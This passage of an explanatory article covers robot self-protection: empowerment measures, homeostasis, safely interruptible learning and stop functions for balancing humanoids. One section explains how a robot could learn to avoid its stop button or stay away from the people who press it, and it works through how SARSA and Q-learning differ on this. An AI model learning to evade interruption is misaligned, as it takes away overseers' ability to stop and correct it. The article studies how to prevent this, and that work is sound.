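Here s is the agent's current state, A is its next action or series of actions, and S′ is what it senses afterwards. I is mutual information, the quantity that Díaz Ledezma and Haddadin used to find how a robot's signals are related. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is log₂ of the number of results the agent can tell apart.

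Take an arm with three joints that can each move to three positions:

| Condition of the arm | Distinguishable postures | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27 | 4.75 |
| One joint locked | 9 | 3.17 |
| Two joints locked | 3 | 1.58 |
| No power | 1 | 0 |

Damage that makes movements unreliable also lowers empowerment, because the robot's actions then determine less of what it senses. A broken encoder lowers it too, because the robot can no longer tell its postures apart. A robot that acts to keep its empowerment high therefore has a reason to avoid many kinds of damage that nobody listed in advance.

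Salge and Polani apply the measure in three ways that roughly correspond to Asimov's laws. The robot preserves its own empowerment, which protects it. It preserves a human partner's empowerment, since an injured or trapped person can do less. It also preserves the person's influence over what the robot senses, which keeps it responsive to them. They demonstrate this in simple scenarios meant to show that the principle can work. The measure's main attraction is that the same definition applies to very different bodies.

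Someone still has to decide how to weigh a person's empowerment against the robot's. The measure also counts options without regard to their value, so a robot that keeps its options open might stay out of a narrow pipe it was built to inspect.

This approach also handles slow wear poorly. A gear that will fail next week has no effect on what the robot can do in the next ten seconds, and looking further ahead soon requires much more computation. With ten possible actions per step, there are 100,000 five-step sequences and 10 billion ten-step sequences. The robot also needs a model that predicts how its actions could damage it, but a robot that is still exploring doesn't have one.

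### A stake in its own condition

In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio argue that robots should have something like homeostasis, the process by which living things keep conditions such as temperature and energy within a range they can survive. The robots would have soft bodies full of sensors and face a real risk of harm. Events would then matter to a robot because they affect its own condition, and this might lead to something equivalent to feeling.

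Their idea is useful even if the robot feels nothing. A robot that regulates its motor temperature can respond before anything breaks, whereas a penalty for damage comes only afterwards. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target temperature, it is 16 times as large at 20 degrees above the target as at 5 degrees above, so rest becomes more urgent as the motor heats up. Ségas and colleagues' work on heat in four-legged robots shows that a policy can learn to manage temperature.

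The case for giving robots feelings is much more speculative. Man and Damasio did not build such a robot, and nobody knows how to test whether one would feel anything. Making a robot vulnerable on purpose also removes the toughness that let the Open Ant explore with little damage. Man and Damasio suggest that a feeling machine should share the feelings of others so that it would not protect itself at their expense, but engineers can't yet create or check such feelings.

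### Could a robot learn to avoid being stopped?

A robot without power has no empowerment, and a robot that protects its own condition has a reason to avoid a stop that would make it fall. A simple damage penalty might have the same effect. The argument runs:

1. The robot loses reward when it is damaged.
2. Stopping the robot tends to damage it.
3. The learning algorithm counts this damage against the robot's earlier choices.
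4. The robot can do something that makes a stop less likely.
5. So the robot may learn to do that.

Damage lowers the reward in some of the systems described earlier, such as OopsieVerse, but not in others, such as the Open Ant. But the argument doesn't depend on a damage penalty. A robot rewarded for the distance it walks also loses reward when someone stops it, and the penalty makes that loss larger.

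Whether stopping damages a robot depends on its body. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* points out that cutting the power usually makes a stationary arm safe, but many humanoids need power to stay upright. AutoRT's robots did not have to balance, so a stop was unlikely to damage them.

A robot's software can't override a well-designed hardware button, but the robot could still learn to stay away from the people who press it. To do that, it would need information about where they are, which a walking policy that uses only joint angles and tilt does not have. Some ways of avoiding being stopped are desirable. If supervisors press the button whenever a robot flails its arms, the robot should learn to stop flailing rather than learn to flail where nobody can see it.

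The argument therefore holds for some robots, provided the learning algorithm attributes the stop to the robot's own choices. It does not apply to a policy trained in simulation without stops and then left unchanged. Researchers have also tested whether AI systems without bodies resist being shut down, but those tests do not involve physical damage.

### Learning as if nobody will press the button

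*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines the role of the learning algorithm. It describes a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, a person shuts the robot down and brings it inside. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors even though its owners would rather it went out.

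The algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of an action. SARSA, which controlled the simulated Leo, uses

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and a′ is the action that the robot actually takes there. Q is the estimated long-run reward and γ the discount factor. If a person forces the robot to stop, a′ is the stop. Another common algorithm, Q-learning, uses

r + γ max Q(s′, a)

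where the maximum is over all actions a. It assumes that the robot will take the best action next, whatever really happens.

Suppose a humanoid can take a short route past a workbench for a reward of 10, or a longer route for 8. Half the time, someone at the workbench cuts its power, and the fall costs 20. Without discounting, the short route has these values:

| Learning method | Value of the short route | Route the robot learns |
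|---|---|---|
| SARSA | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5 | Long |
| Q-learning | the larger of 10 and −20 = 10 | Short |
| Corrected SARSA | 10 | Short |
| Q-learning with the fall recorded as a result of walking | ½ × 10 + ½ × (−20) = −5 | Long |

Orseau and Armstrong correct SARSA by replacing the forced action in the formula with the one the robot's own policy would have chosen. The robot still stops, but it learns as if it had been free to continue.

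The last row shows how easily the correction can fail. If the robot commands a step as the power goes off, and the software records the step as the cause of the fall, Q-learning is biased too. To prevent this, the software has to record the power cut as the action until the robot has finished falling.

Preventing the fall would not be enough on its own. If a stop did no damage but ended the walk with no reward, the short route's value under SARSA would be 5, still less than 8.

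Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning and the corrected SARSA eventually behave as if interruptions would never happen. The proof assumes a finite number of states and enough exploration. To guarantee that exploration, the robot must sometimes ignore a stop command early in training, with the chance of ignoring it shrinking towards zero. This is acceptable in a simulator, but an emergency button that sometimes fails is not safe to rely on.

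A robot should learn to be indifferent to its stop button, whereas it is supposed to avoid interventions by *SafeExplorer*'s backup controller. But a robot that learns as if nobody will cut its power has no reason to take a stable stance near the workbench, where a power cut is likely. Engineers therefore have to make the stop itself safer.

### How to stop a robot that has to balance

Industrial machines have several kinds of stop. A Category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. A Category 1 stop keeps the motors powered until the machine halts, then cuts the power. A Category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine halts.

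Digit, a two-legged warehouse robot from Agility Robotics, has a Category 1 stop. According to Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*, pressing the emergency button leaves the motors powered until the robot can stop without falling over. Digit also has a separate safety controller, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*.

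For a balancing robot, neither a controlled stop nor an immediate power cut is always safer. In a controlled stop, a robot that slows steadily from 1 metre per second and takes a second to stop travels another half metre, which could be enough to hit someone. A controlled stop also needs working motors and balance software, and a fault in one of them may be why someone pressed the button. Cutting the power immediately avoids relying on them, but the robot may then fall on the person the stop was meant to protect.

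One solution is for the robot to reach a stable posture before anyone needs to press the button. Agility's newer Digit 5, introduced in September 2026, watches for people and moves away, stops or sits down when it detects someone. A seated robot doesn't fall as far if it loses power. The robot's reaction to people is programmed, although *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes it as cowering.

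Earlier versions of Agility's humanoid robot Digit had to work behind barriers. Agility designed the new version to work without them, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026). But legged humanoids are still less predictable and riskier around people than similar robots on wheels.

### Standards still in draft

Prather and Keller's report came from a study group at the engineering association IEEE. The group considers falling the main safety problem with humanoids, according to MIT Technology Review. Existing standards were not written for this problem. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, the rules for industrial robots do not cover the risks of moving around, those for driverless trucks exclude machines that balance, and those for service robots do not apply in factories.

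ISO's committee draft for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill the gap. *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* covers robots with legs, wheels or other means of moving that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition therefore includes robots for which cutting the power can create a hazard. The draft's public summary does not specify which stop functions a robot must have. The draft leaves the integration of robots into workplaces to a second part and excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls.

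Manufacturers can't certify a robot against the standard until ISO finishes it. ISO's revised standard *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* is further along, with a final draft awaiting approval.

Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry wants these standards in place by 2028, covering areas including testing, safety and ethics. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to start working outside safety cages within 18 months, well before he thinks the standards will be ready.
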